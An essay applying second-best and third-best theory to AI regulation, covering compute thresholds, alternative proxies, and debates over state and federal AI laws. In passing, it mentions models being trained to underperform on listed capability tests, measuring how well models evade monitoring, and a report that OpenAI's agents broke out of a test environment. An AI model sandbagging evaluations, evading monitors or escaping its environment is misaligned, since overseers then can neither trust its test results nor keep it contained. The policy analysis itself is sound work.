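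Suppose instead that good tests exist but Congress will not give the regulator power to refuse release. The tests are still useful, but customers, insurers and courts would have to do some of the regulator's job of acting on the results. Publishing the results therefore becomes much more important than under full licensing, where companies could send them to the regulator in confidence. Some other parts of the rule need little redesign. Whistleblower protection, for example, is probably worth having with or without licensing.

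Legal safeguards depend on one another in the same way. Morriss (1997), in *Implications of Second-Best Theory for Administrative and Regulatory Law*, imagines a regulator who knows everything and cannot be bribed. Legislative review of rules could only hinder this regulator, but it may protect the public from one who favors the companies it oversees. Copying a procedure from a well-run agency to a weak one, or the reverse, can therefore make regulation worse.

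Redesigning a rule requires some idea of how its parts interact, including how companies will respond if it covers only some of their safety work, and often nobody knows this.

### What to do when the interactions are unknown

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed an answer in 1977, the theory of third best. Ng argued that officials should still follow the ideal rule if they have no idea whether problems elsewhere make the best policy stricter or looser than the ideal one, a situation Ng calls "informational poverty".

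Suppose the ideal tax on some good is zero, but distortions elsewhere have moved the best tax to either 5 percent or −5 percent, with equal probability. Let the loss be the square of the distance from the best tax. A government that keeps the tax at zero loses 25 in either case. If it moves to 1 percent, it loses 16 or 36, an average of 26. Moving in the wrong direction adds more to the loss than moving in the right direction removes, so keeping the tax at zero is better on average. The argument works whenever each further step away from the best tax does more damage than the one before.

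Many writers have used Ng's argument to defend simple rules. Lipsey cites a 2008 report in which Australia's Productivity Commission claimed that applying the ideal rule in one place, while ignoring distortions elsewhere, would be "close to the mark".

Lipsey first replies that the same arithmetic favors staying at any starting point. If the present tax is 7 percent and the best tax is equally likely to be 2 or 12 percent, staying at 7 beats a small move in either direction. The argument therefore supports leaving things as they are. It supports the ideal rule only where that rule is already in force, which is rare in an economy where most firms set their own prices and governments intervene in many markets.

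The second reply is that damage cannot keep growing faster and faster. If it did, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole country's welfare to zero. But once the tax is so high that nobody buys peanuts, raising it further changes nothing, so the damage must level off. Where it does, a small change to the tax can do more good than harm on average, even if its effect is uncertain. For this reason Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, found no general presumption in favor of either the ideal rule or the status quo.

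This second reply matters less in practice. In Lipsey's own example with three goods, the change comes only when the tax on Z passes about 106 percent, a rate that Lipsey concedes has little practical value. The 2012 paper also warned that adopting ideal rules one at a time could be seriously harmful. In its model, where one good is taxed at 100 percent, abolishing a tax of up to 61 percent on another good lowers welfare. But this result doesn't show how large the loss is. The effects in the similar example above, 0.02 percent and 1 percent of consumption, suggest that the harm is often modest unless the other distortions are large.

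The first reply is stronger, but it depends on what an ignorant government is assumed to know. Consider an untaxed factory that does 20 of damage per unit. Officials suspect that distortions elsewhere have moved the best tax to either 10 or 30, but they do not know which. With the same squared loss, the loss from a tax of 20 is 100 in either case, while the loss from no tax is 100 or 900, an average of 500. In this case Ng's reasoning supports moving to the ideal tax, as well as staying there, because the ideal tax lies midway between the officials' two guesses.

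In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), Lipsey accepts this conclusion but does not consider a smoky factory a case of informational poverty, because officials know that they want less smoke. He thinks they should tax it, using the best estimate of the harm. He would do nothing only if they could not tell whether the smoke did net harm or net good, partly because research and enforcement are expensive and officials should spend money on them where they know something.

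In *Theory of Third Best* (2017), Ng argued that piecemeal policy can be useful and said he had never tried to refute the general result of second-best theory. Lipsey and Ng agree in *Concluding Comments to the Debate* that both theories are formally correct, but they still disagree about whether Ng's rule applies where the ideal policy is not already in force.

Ng's rule can fail when the guesses are not centered on the ideal, as with monopoly, which only lowers the best tax. In the polluting industry above, if officials think competition and monopoly equally likely, the standard tax of 20 gives welfare of 1800 under competition and 1350 under monopoly. The average is 1575, slightly below the 1600 from no tax. The standard tax beats no tax only if the chance of competition is above about 56 percent. A tax of 8 beats both, with an average of 1620. Officials with only rough odds can therefore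 choose a better policy than either the ideal rule or the status quo.

### Whether regulators can use the theory

Wagner, in *Welfare economics and second-best theory*, doubts that this kind of analysis can guide real policy. Early economists used models to help them think, alongside judgment and practical knowledge that no model can capture. Wagner argues that their successors debate the models themselves, and that second-best theory consists of imaginary categories that nobody can fill with real cases.

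Wagner is right that nobody can write down W and R for a whole economy, and Lipsey agrees that no one has built a model with the main features of a real one. But Lipsey treats the theorem mainly as a warning about what not to do. The monopoly example supports that reading, because an official can see without equations that a polluter with no competitors may already be producing too little, and that a tax would cut its output further. Wagner prefers to start from a presumption in favor of individual liberty. That may be a good starting point, but it is also a simple rule for an economy with many faults, so the same warning applies to it.

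Morriss takes the theorem seriously and draws a skeptical conclusion about regulation. The standard advice for an electricity or telephone monopoly is to let one company serve everyone but make it charge the cost of supplying one more unit. Other imperfections can make a different price better, for example if factories that buy the electricity are monopolists themselves or a competing fuel is mispriced. Experts have disagreed about whether that price should be higher or lower. Alfred Kahn, an economist who also worked as a regulator, thought that these imperfections more often called for a price below cost. In Lancaster's original illustration of the theorem, as Gradoz reports, a regulated monopoly should charge more than cost.

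According to Morriss, regulators could not gather enough information to apply even the simple rule, and a second-best price would require far more. It would also give them more discretion. A regulator who could set a different price for each factory according to its market power would be an obvious target for lobbying, and the public would struggle to tell a justified discount from a favor. The simple rule may set the wrong price, but it limits favoritism at least a little.

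Morriss supports this distrust with the record of American regulators. Before 1983, they had refused to let electric utilities recover perhaps a few hundred million dollars of costs in total. Between 1984 and 1988, they refused more than 11.6 billion dollars. The legal scholar Richard Pierce doubted that a whole generation of good managers had suddenly become incompetent, and suspected politics. But utilities had made enormous investments in nuclear plants that turned out badly, so some of the increase may have been deserved, and the figures do not show how much was political.

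Kahn had already answered part of this case by arguing that any policy might do more harm than good because of problems elsewhere in the economy, but so might having no policy. Uncertainty about interactions is therefore not a reason to prefer leaving an industry alone. Morriss's argument about discretion still holds, because a complicated rule gives interest groups more to manipulate than a simple one does, and a designer should count that against the complicated rule.

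Morriss would require people who propose a regulation to show that it achieves "some readily measurable goal". Lipsey also prefers narrower goals, such as finding the cheapest way to reach a given level of pollution. Such goals let regulators check whether a policy worked, but they can hide the problem the theorem identifies. In the monopoly example, the tax of 20 reduces pollution damage from 800 to 600. A regulator who aimed to cut pollution by a quarter would report success, although welfare had fallen by 250.

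## Choosing a measurable stand-in for the risk

Officials can rarely measure harm itself, so they have to measure something else, even though measurable goals can mislead them, as the tax on the polluting monopolist showed. Regulators count tons of sulfur dioxide, although the damage from each ton depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. The harm from second-hand smoke depends on who else is in the room, but every smoker pays the same tax on a pack of cigarettes. These rules use proxies because charging for the harm itself would cost too much to administer, require measurements nobody takes, or fail politically.

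### What a proxy costs

A government that has to base its Pigouvian taxes on a proxy will charge some products too much and others too little. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, showed how to measure the loss from these errors with a regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts harm from the proxy. The line's predictions are the best available charges. The regression's R-squared, a number between 0 and 1, is both the share of the variation in harm that the proxy accounts for and the share of the achievable gain that the proxy-based charges capture.

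This holds if the harm per unit stays the same whatever the charge, sales fall in a straight line as charges rise, and the market has no other faults. The errors in the charges must also be unrelated to how strongly buyers respond, and close substitutes must not tend to have similar errors. If close substitutes do have similar errors, R-squared understates how well the proxy works, because buyers would seldom switch between an overcharged product and an undercharged one.

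Suppose four products do 1, 3, 5 and 7 of harm per unit sold. Each extra unit of charge cuts sales of a product by one, and nobody switches between products. A charge of t on a product with harm h then prevents t sales and th of harm. It also costs buyers something. Without a charge, people buy until the last unit is worth only what it costs to make, so the first lost sale costs them almost nothing and the last costs them t. The average is t/2, so the total cost to buyers is t²/2, and the net gain is

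th − t²/2

This is largest when t equals h, as the Pigouvian tax requires. Other charges capture less of the gain, and some do damage:

| Charges on the products with harm 1, 3, 5 and 7 | Net gain | Share of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 (ideal) | 42 | 100% |
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 40 | 95% |
| 0, 0, 6, 6 | 36 | 86% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 32 | 76% |
| 0, 6, 0, 6 | 24 | 57% |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 10% |
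| 8, 8, 0, 0 | −32 | −76% |

A government that knows only the average harm can charge 4 on everything and capture 76 percent of the ideal gain. If it can also sort the products into a safer pair and a more harmful pair, it can charge 2 on the safer pair and 6 on the other, and capture 95 percent.

That sorting has an R-squared of 0.8. The harms differ from their average of 4 by 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the squares of these gaps add up to 20. Each harm differs from its class charge by 1, so the squares of those gaps add up to 4, and 1 − 4/20 is 0.8. This is lower than 95 percent because R-squared measures improvement over the uniform charge, not over no charge. Moving from a uniform charge to the ideal would add 10 to the net gain, and the two classes add 8 of that. A rule based on a proxy with a low R-squared can therefore still be very useful, as long as the average charge is about right.

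### When a badly aimed rule beats nothing

Adding up the net gains for all the products shows when a set of charges is better than none. The total is positive when the harm prevented exceeds the cost to buyers, that is, when

Σt² < 2Σth

The sum of the squared charges must be less than twice the sum of each charge multiplied by its product's harm. If every covered product has the same charge, that charge must be less than twice the products' average harm.

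A rule might charge only the two least harmful products, perhaps because their makers are the easiest to find. Their average harm is 2, so any charge below 4 beats doing nothing. The best charge is 2, but it captures only a tenth of the ideal gain. At a charge of 8, the squared charges add up to 128, the other side of the condition is 64, and the rule does as much damage as a uniform charge of 4 does good.

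A light rule can therefore help a little even if it is poorly targeted, but a heavy rule needs to be well targeted. The condition does not include harmful products that escape the charge. Missing them wastes an opportunity but does not by itself make the rule worse than no rule.

That changes if buyers switch to a product the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a share d of the lost sales moves to the product with harm 7. A charge of t on the two least harmful products then prevents 4t of harm but adds 14dt through switching. If more than two-sevenths of the lost sales move, even a tiny charge makes things worse.

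### How good proxies are in practice

Proxies that sound equally sensible can perform very differently. Fuel-economy rules treat two car models with the same rating alike, even though people may drive one much farther than the other before scrapping it. Jacobsen and colleagues found that fuel-economy ratings explained only 29 percent of the variation in lifetime carbon emissions across models, so fuel-economy policies capture only about a quarter to a third of the gain from a policy that also took account of how long cars last. By contrast, regulators who relied on the older, less accurate laboratory tests of fuel economy still got more than 95 percent of the gain that perfect tests would have allowed.

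Fuel is also a weak proxy for the pollution that cars produce. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that even the best possible gasoline tax would remove less than a third of the economic loss from that pollution, because cars differ in how much they pollute per gallon and their drivers differ in how much they cut back when fuel costs more. Unlike the 29 percent, their estimate compares the tax with having no tax, so it bears more directly on whether to have the tax. The tax is still worth having for its effect on pollution.

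### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Nobody can run this regression for AI, because nobody has a reliable figure for the harm each model does. The theory is still a guide to what to ask about a proxy: how well it separates dangerous models from safe ones, how heavy the duties that depend on it are, and what companies will do to avoid being covered by it.

Lawmakers chose training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Researchers had found that a model's performance improves predictably with the compute used to train it, a pattern described by scaling laws. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people rely on them. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a company that rents out the computers can check the figure without learning how the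 model works. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies.

An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's transparency law uses the same threshold.

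Heim and Koessler would use compute to trigger notification and testing, then use the test results, rather than compute alone, to determine which further safety measures a company must take. This fits the condition for a mis-aimed rule, because reporting a harmless model is a small burden on its developer. A compute threshold can therefore be worthwhile even if it catches many harmless models. The threshold would have to be much more accurate if crossing it meant a ban or a year's delay.

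### How a compute line decays

A fixed computing threshold can cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They projected how much computing power the industry would have, then used past patterns to divide it among models of different sizes. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator that planned to review a handful of models a year would have to hire many more people or review each model less carefully.

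The same line can come to cover too few models as developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model while staying far below the American line.

Counting compute has also become harder. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages. OpenAI's o1 model scored 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o, its apparent base model, scored 48 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for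 pretraining. The comparison is rough, because some of the gain came from letting o1 reason longer about each question and OpenAI has not confirmed how the two models are related. But if it is even roughly right, each operation of this later training improved the model far more than an operation of further pretraining would have.

Rules may leave other uses of compute out of the total. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and rules usually count only the small model's own training. DistilBERT, an early language model trained this way, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of that model's training compute. Companies also train separate models to grade another model's answers during training, and lawmakers have generally left out that compute too.

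Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually took around 1 percent as much compute, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That was reasonable in 2024, but Epoch AI later found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and might soon make up most of the total. California's law counts later training too, but its total still gives every operation the same weight.

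The clearest evidence that the threshold is becoming outdated came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after pretraining, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified in a post relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). So most of that year's models from one leading developer appear to fall below the threshold that American lawmakers set to identify frontier models. One forum reply guessed that the largest Claude models used more, in which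 case the threshold still covers Anthropic's most powerful systems.

Kaplan also thinks outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Claude models used. The forecast for 2028 relies on such estimates, so it is probably too high if outsiders overestimated other companies' models too. However, the dataset behind the forecast leaves out many smaller models, which tends to make it too low.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring more of these efficient models back in, but it would add costs elsewhere. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected to such a proposal days before Kaplan's disclosure. He argued that it would burden smaller developers, help richer ones, and set the threshold about 100 times below the leading models. That multiple now looks too large for some leading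 models, since a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations uses less than ten times the threshold. The worry about smaller developers remains, and it grows as computing gets cheaper, but it also depends on what the rule requires of developers above the threshold. A short report to the government would hardly change who can compete, though an expensive audit might.

Legal scholars call this kind of failure *governance misspecification*. Lawmakers write a rule in terms of a proxy, the proxy drifts away from the rule's purpose, and the rule keeps applying to the proxy. The scholars borrowed the term from AI research, where a system with a badly specified goal pursues that goal literally instead of doing what its designers wanted. The proxy can drift without anyone cheating. Anthropic, for example, had commercial reasons to train efficiently whatever the law said.

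The decay also affects Plan A, whose checks rely on dangerous models needing large data centers. After Kaplan's disclosure, some forum users concluded that the plan's pause could not last as long as its designers hoped. Whether they are right depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which Kaplan's figure does not show.

### What the alternatives miss

Other proxies avoid some of these problems but add problems of their own.

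| Proxy | When officials can know it | What it misses | How companies can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient and distilled models | Move work into stages that the law does not count |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Gains from reinforcement learning | Do more reinforcement learning, or choose favorable test data |
| Capability tests | After at least part of the training | Abilities that testers fail to draw out | Train the model to do badly on the listed tests, or test it with a small budget |
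| Developer revenue or spending | Yearly, from accounts | Small or new companies with dangerous models | Split the company, or shift costs to a partner |

**Pretraining loss** measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, so lower is better. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go past it.

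Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and explaining why a limit on loss would not be enough. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Each company also measures loss on its own data, so the same numerical limit would mean different things for different companies.

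Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry safety risks of its own. They would be like the buyer in the four-product example who switches to the product with harm 7. Anthropic instead proposes combining several measures, including the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work.

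**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what regulators care about. Unlike a compute threshold, they also reward a company for making its model safer. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen, the model may pass a test it would otherwise have failed, but it stays above the compute threshold because the removal doesn't reduce the compute used.

Tests come too late to be the only filter, though. A company can run them only after it has at least partly trained a model, and by then someone could steal the model or it could cause harm inside the company. For this reason, Heim and Koessler rejected tests as a first filter but recommended them for deciding which safety measures a model needs.

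A test also reveals only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some recent models keep improving when given more compute per task than they ever had in training, which makes testing for dangerous abilities much harder. A model that fails a task when a tester spends 100 dollars on it may succeed when a criminal group spends 100,000. A law could specify the testing budget, but any figure would itself be a proxy for what an attacker could afford.

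Tests also become less useful as models improve. The evaluator METR compares models with skilled people on the same tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimization. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer separates the more dangerous models from the rest, so a law that names particular tests can become outdated, just as one that sets a compute threshold can.

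A rule based on **developer size** applies to the company rather than the model. Under *entity-based regulation*, companies that are large enough, or spend enough on AI, must manage the risks of all their work. Officials then need not decide how to count distillation or reinforcement learning. They can also cover what happens inside the company before release, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Epoch AI suggests organization-level rules as one way to rely less on exact definitions of compute.

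A company's size does not always match the danger it poses. California's main size test is revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year, which lawmakers raised from 100 million while narrowing the bill. A new company with billions from investors and no sales would fall below either threshold, whatever it built. So would a small team that distilled a powerful model from someone else's.

A threshold based on compute spending would cover the well-funded newcomer, but a fixed figure can become outdated quickly. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against 433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A threshold of a billion dollars a year would have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a leading developer, and Anthropic now spends that much in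 about nine days. Total spending also includes the cost of serving customers, so it can be high for a company with a popular but harmless product.

When lawmakers combine proxies, it matters whether a duty applies only when all the tests are met or when any one is. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, most duties in California's law apply only when the company passes the revenue test and the model passes 10^26 operations. Requiring both keeps the burden on small companies low, but it lets through any model that either test misses. If either were enough, the law would cover more of the dangerous models, along with the harmless ones that each test catches by mistake. Requiring just one test makes more sense for light duties such as reporting, and requiring both for expensive ones.

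### Who moves the line

Any fixed number will probably need changing, so lawmakers have to decide who can change it. California cautiously left that power with its legislature. Each year the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions and recommends changes to the legislature, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The first review is due by January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. The state's own expert report had recommended thresholds that were "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", as BCLP's *From Veto to Victory* notes. The yearly recommendations keep the problem visible, but legislators don't have to act on them. In the EU, officials can raise or lower the threshold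 themselves.

A regulator with that power can correct the rule faster, but companies just above the line will lobby to raise it, and those far above it may want it lowered to burden their smaller rivals. The right direction also isn't always obvious. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower a compute line, because models then need less compute to reach the same ability. Cheaper computing, or evidence that the models covered are harmless, is a reason to raise it. A law could require the regulator to publish its evidence for each change, which would at least make favoritism easier to spot.

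Another option is a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. They expected it to catch about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. That keeps the regulator's work manageable, but the danger can change even if the number of covered models stays steady. The rule would stop covering a model that could help someone attack a power grid once a rival trained one twenty times larger, even though the first model would be no safer. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret, and the richest developer could free its smaller competitors from the rule by training a bigger model.

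## Comparing the second-best rule with doing nothing

A rule that relies on a proxy will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Before rejecting it for those errors, a legislator has to ask what would happen instead. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) complained that economists often skipped this step. They compared an existing institution with an ideal one, found a gap, and concluded that the institution was inefficient. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare real institutions with real alternatives.

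Demsetz mainly criticized Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private companies would spend too little on invention, and that the government or another nonprofit body should therefore pay for research. Demsetz replied that looking only at how private companies perform can't show whether a government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches only the first of two contestants and then gives the prize to the second.

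Demsetz thought this approach encouraged three mistakes. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to assume that an alternative works well without examining it. The "free lunch" fallacy is to call something inefficient because it is incomplete, without asking what it would cost to complete it. For example, mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up costs more than it is worth, and nobody considers this inefficient. The "people could be different" fallacy is to treat ordinary behavior, such as avoiding risk or working less when the boss is away, as a flaw that a better system would remove.

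Supporters and opponents of regulation can both make these mistakes. Someone who wants a licensing agency because companies cut corners also has to consider how the agency would behave with its actual budget and staff and under pressure from lobbyists. If an opponent rejects a law because its enforcers would be short of staff, they have to consider how companies would behave with no enforcers. Demsetz did not claim that markets always do better than regulation.

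In a passage that Conversable Economist (2021) reprints, Demsetz still uses the ideal as a standard for measuring how far each real option falls short. That shortfall has to be measured in results, because the tax on the polluting monopolist copied part of the ideal policy and still left people worse off. Demsetz himself may have found the advice hard to follow, since Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, calls his 1967 paper on property rights a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

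### What to count

The federal AI bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June 2026 illustrates what a comparison with doing nothing must include. The examples come from *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

| What to count | Question | Example from the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit | How much harm would the rule prevent? | Outside audits, under standards that a federal agency writes and can update |
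| Compliance and enforcement costs | What would companies and the government spend? | The companies' audits and reports, and 100 million dollars a year for CAISI |
| Responses of the regulated | What would companies do differently, including to avoid the rule? | Companies that pay their own auditors would favor lenient ones, so CAISI would license the auditors |
| Effect on later rules | Would a better rule become more or less likely? | States could not regulate AI development for three years, and Congress might never strengthen the federal law |
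| What would happen anyway | What would existing laws, courts, companies and officials do without the rule? | State laws would stay in force and probably get stronger, while the White House handled emergencies case by case |

The last row affects all the others. California, New York and Illinois already had transparency laws, so the draft's transparency requirements would have added less than it seemed. Bullock thinks they would still have added something, because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the safety documents that companies publish. California's law lets a company comply with a brief, general document.

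On the first three rows, Bullock preferred the draft to the state laws and called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would have blocked the stronger laws that states were likely to pass between 2027 and 2029. A legislator who compared the draft only with the state laws of June 2026 would have missed this harm.

Doing nothing also had drawbacks. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock expects more improvised decisions like this if Congress does not act, and so wanted Congress to narrow the draft's ban on state laws and then pass the bill. When a single provision makes a bill worse than doing nothing, amending the bill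 is often a realistic alternative.

### The dispute over state AI safety laws

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. The bill would require them to write and publish a safety plan, and would bar them from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of a disaster, such as one that killed 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

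In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, Frazier (2025) objected that nobody agrees on which precautions are reasonable, so judges with little training in AI would decide. Later courts might then feel bound by their early mistakes. A large company could treat a 10 million dollar fine as a cost of doing business, while the same fine could destroy a small one. An attorney general with few staff might also sue small companies first because they have fewer lawyers. The bill required yearly audits, but there were not enough qualified auditors. Each state might also end up with its own version of the law. Frazier concluded that such laws risk "doing more harm than good" and preferred a federal approach.

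Ball and Rozenshtein raised similar concerns a year earlier, in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), about California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. They doubted that a state with a $60 billion budget deficit could hire the experts it needed. Their main objection was that California, where most of the leading companies are based, would decide how much AI risk to accept on behalf of people in other states, who cannot vote there. They accepted that the bill was a good bet for anyone convinced that a catastrophe was likely soon and that preventing it was worth the delay to useful AI.

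In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) replied that most of these criticisms apply to any law. Every law has some vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget, and the same fine hurts a small company more than a large one. Rejecting RAISE would make sense only if its critics could describe a better law and had reason to expect Congress to offer it. Salib, who is skeptical of AI regulation in general, thought a typical bill from Congress would be worse.

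Salib also argued that RAISE did well on the critics' own criteria. It would cover few startups, because few can spend $100 million on training. Companies would choose their own precautions, private citizens could not sue, and penalties were capped. One state law cannot create a patchwork when no other state has such a law, and later states could copy it. If states did pass conflicting laws, Congress could override them.

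Salib's reply works best against the complaint about vagueness, although Montana's speed law shows that a vague standard can make a law fail. The bill's ban on "unreasonable risk" is vague in much the same way as Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed. The duty to write and publish a safety plan is far clearer, so much of the bill would still have been workable.

It is also hard to criticize the same law for both weak enforcement and heavy burdens, because if the attorney general rarely sues, the law prevents less harm but also costs companies less. Frazier avoids this contradiction by predicting that enforcement would be weak against large companies and harsh against small ones. Harsh enforcement against small companies would be a real drawback compared with no law, but the spending threshold limits how small those companies could be.

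Salib's general reply does not answer the objection that one state would decide for the whole country, because that objection applies only to some laws. Accepting a state law might still be right if the only alternative is no law, but that depends on whether a federal law is coming. Ball and Rozenshtein also rejected relying on Congress to override a bad state law later, because companies plan their AI investments years ahead and the law could do lasting damage before Congress removed it.

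Salib's forecast about Congress has held so far. New York's governor signed RAISE that December (Mintz 2026), and a year later Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI. But the chance of a better law can change quickly. Salib also described the Trump administration as firmly opposed to AI safety regulation, yet by mid-2026 it was reviewing models before release.

### Holding out for a stronger law

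Suppose a legislature can pass a weak law now that does 4 units of good a year, net of costs. A strong law would do 10 units a year but could take effect only after year three. The legislature looks ten years ahead. If it waits for the strong law, the chance of getting it is p. If it passes the weak law first, the chance that the strong one later replaces it is q.

Holding out produces nothing for three years, then 10 a year for seven years if the strong law arrives. On average this is worth

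7 × 10 × p = 70p

Passing the weak law produces 4 a year for three years, or 12. The last seven years are worth 70 if the strong law arrives and 28 if it does not, so the total is

12 + 70q + 28(1 − q) = 40 + 42q

If p is below about 57 percent, holding out is worth less than 40, so passing the weak law is better even if it makes the strong one impossible. Above that point, the answer depends on q:

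| Chance of the strong law when holding out (p) | Value of holding out | Passing the weak law is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 0% |
| 60% | 42 | 5% |
| 70% | 49 | 21% |
| 80% | 56 | 38% |
| 90% | 63 | 55% |
| 100% | 70 | 71% |

If p is 90 percent, holding out is the better choice only if the weak law lowers the chance of a strong one by more than about 35 percentage points. The threshold is this high because the weak law produces benefits every year, including the three when the strong law is not available.

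These results depend on illustrative numbers. If the weak law did just 1 unit of good a year, passing it would be worth 10 + 63q, so with p at 50 percent it would be worth passing only if q were above about 40 percent. Frazier's claim that RAISE might do more harm than good corresponds to a negative yearly value. If the weak law did 2 units of harm a year, passing it would be worth −20 + 84q. With p at 30 percent, q would have to be above about 49 percent, so a harmful law would be worth passing only if it made a good one much more likely.

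Timing matters at least as much. If the strong law could not arrive until after year six, holding out would be worth at most 40 and passing the weak law at least 40. The same is true if the strong law could arrive after year three but the legislature cared only about the next five years. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years therefore have a strong reason to accept a weak law now.

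That reason is weaker if almost all the danger comes late. Suppose the weak law does no good in the first three years because models are not yet dangerous. Passing it is then worth 28 + 42q, and if p is 90 percent, q has to be above 83 percent for passing it to be better than waiting. Someone who thinks the worst risks are still several years away, and that a strong law is very likely, can reasonably wait for one.

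Much of the dispute over state laws is about p. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. During the debate over SB 1047, David Rubenstein, a law professor speaking on a Lawfare podcast, predicted that AI laws would become harder to pass as more people got involved. But by December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI before it. This evidence doesn't give a precise figure for p, but in the main example q matters only if p is above 57 percent. Estimating q is probably even harder, because a weak law might build support for a stronger one or satisfy the demand for it.

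### Waiting to learn more

A legislature might also wait because it expects to learn how dangerous AI is. The economics of this choice comes from work on land use, such as Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers development that permanently destroys a natural area. If people may later learn that the area is very valuable, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, because it keeps both choices open. Economists call this benefit *quasi-option value*.

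The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example of a forest that a government can preserve or turn into farmland. If the government preserves the forest for now, it will later learn whether the forest is valuable. Clearing it at that point gives a total benefit of 140 either way, while continuing to preserve it gives 320 if the forest is valuable and 60 if it isn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a government that commits to preserving the forest forever can expect 190. One that waits and then picks the better option can expect 230, and the extra 40 comes from being able to act on what it learns.

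Waiting has this value only if it brings information, and the value may matter less than the basic estimates of cost and benefit. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but affected the decision much less than ordinary questions did, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

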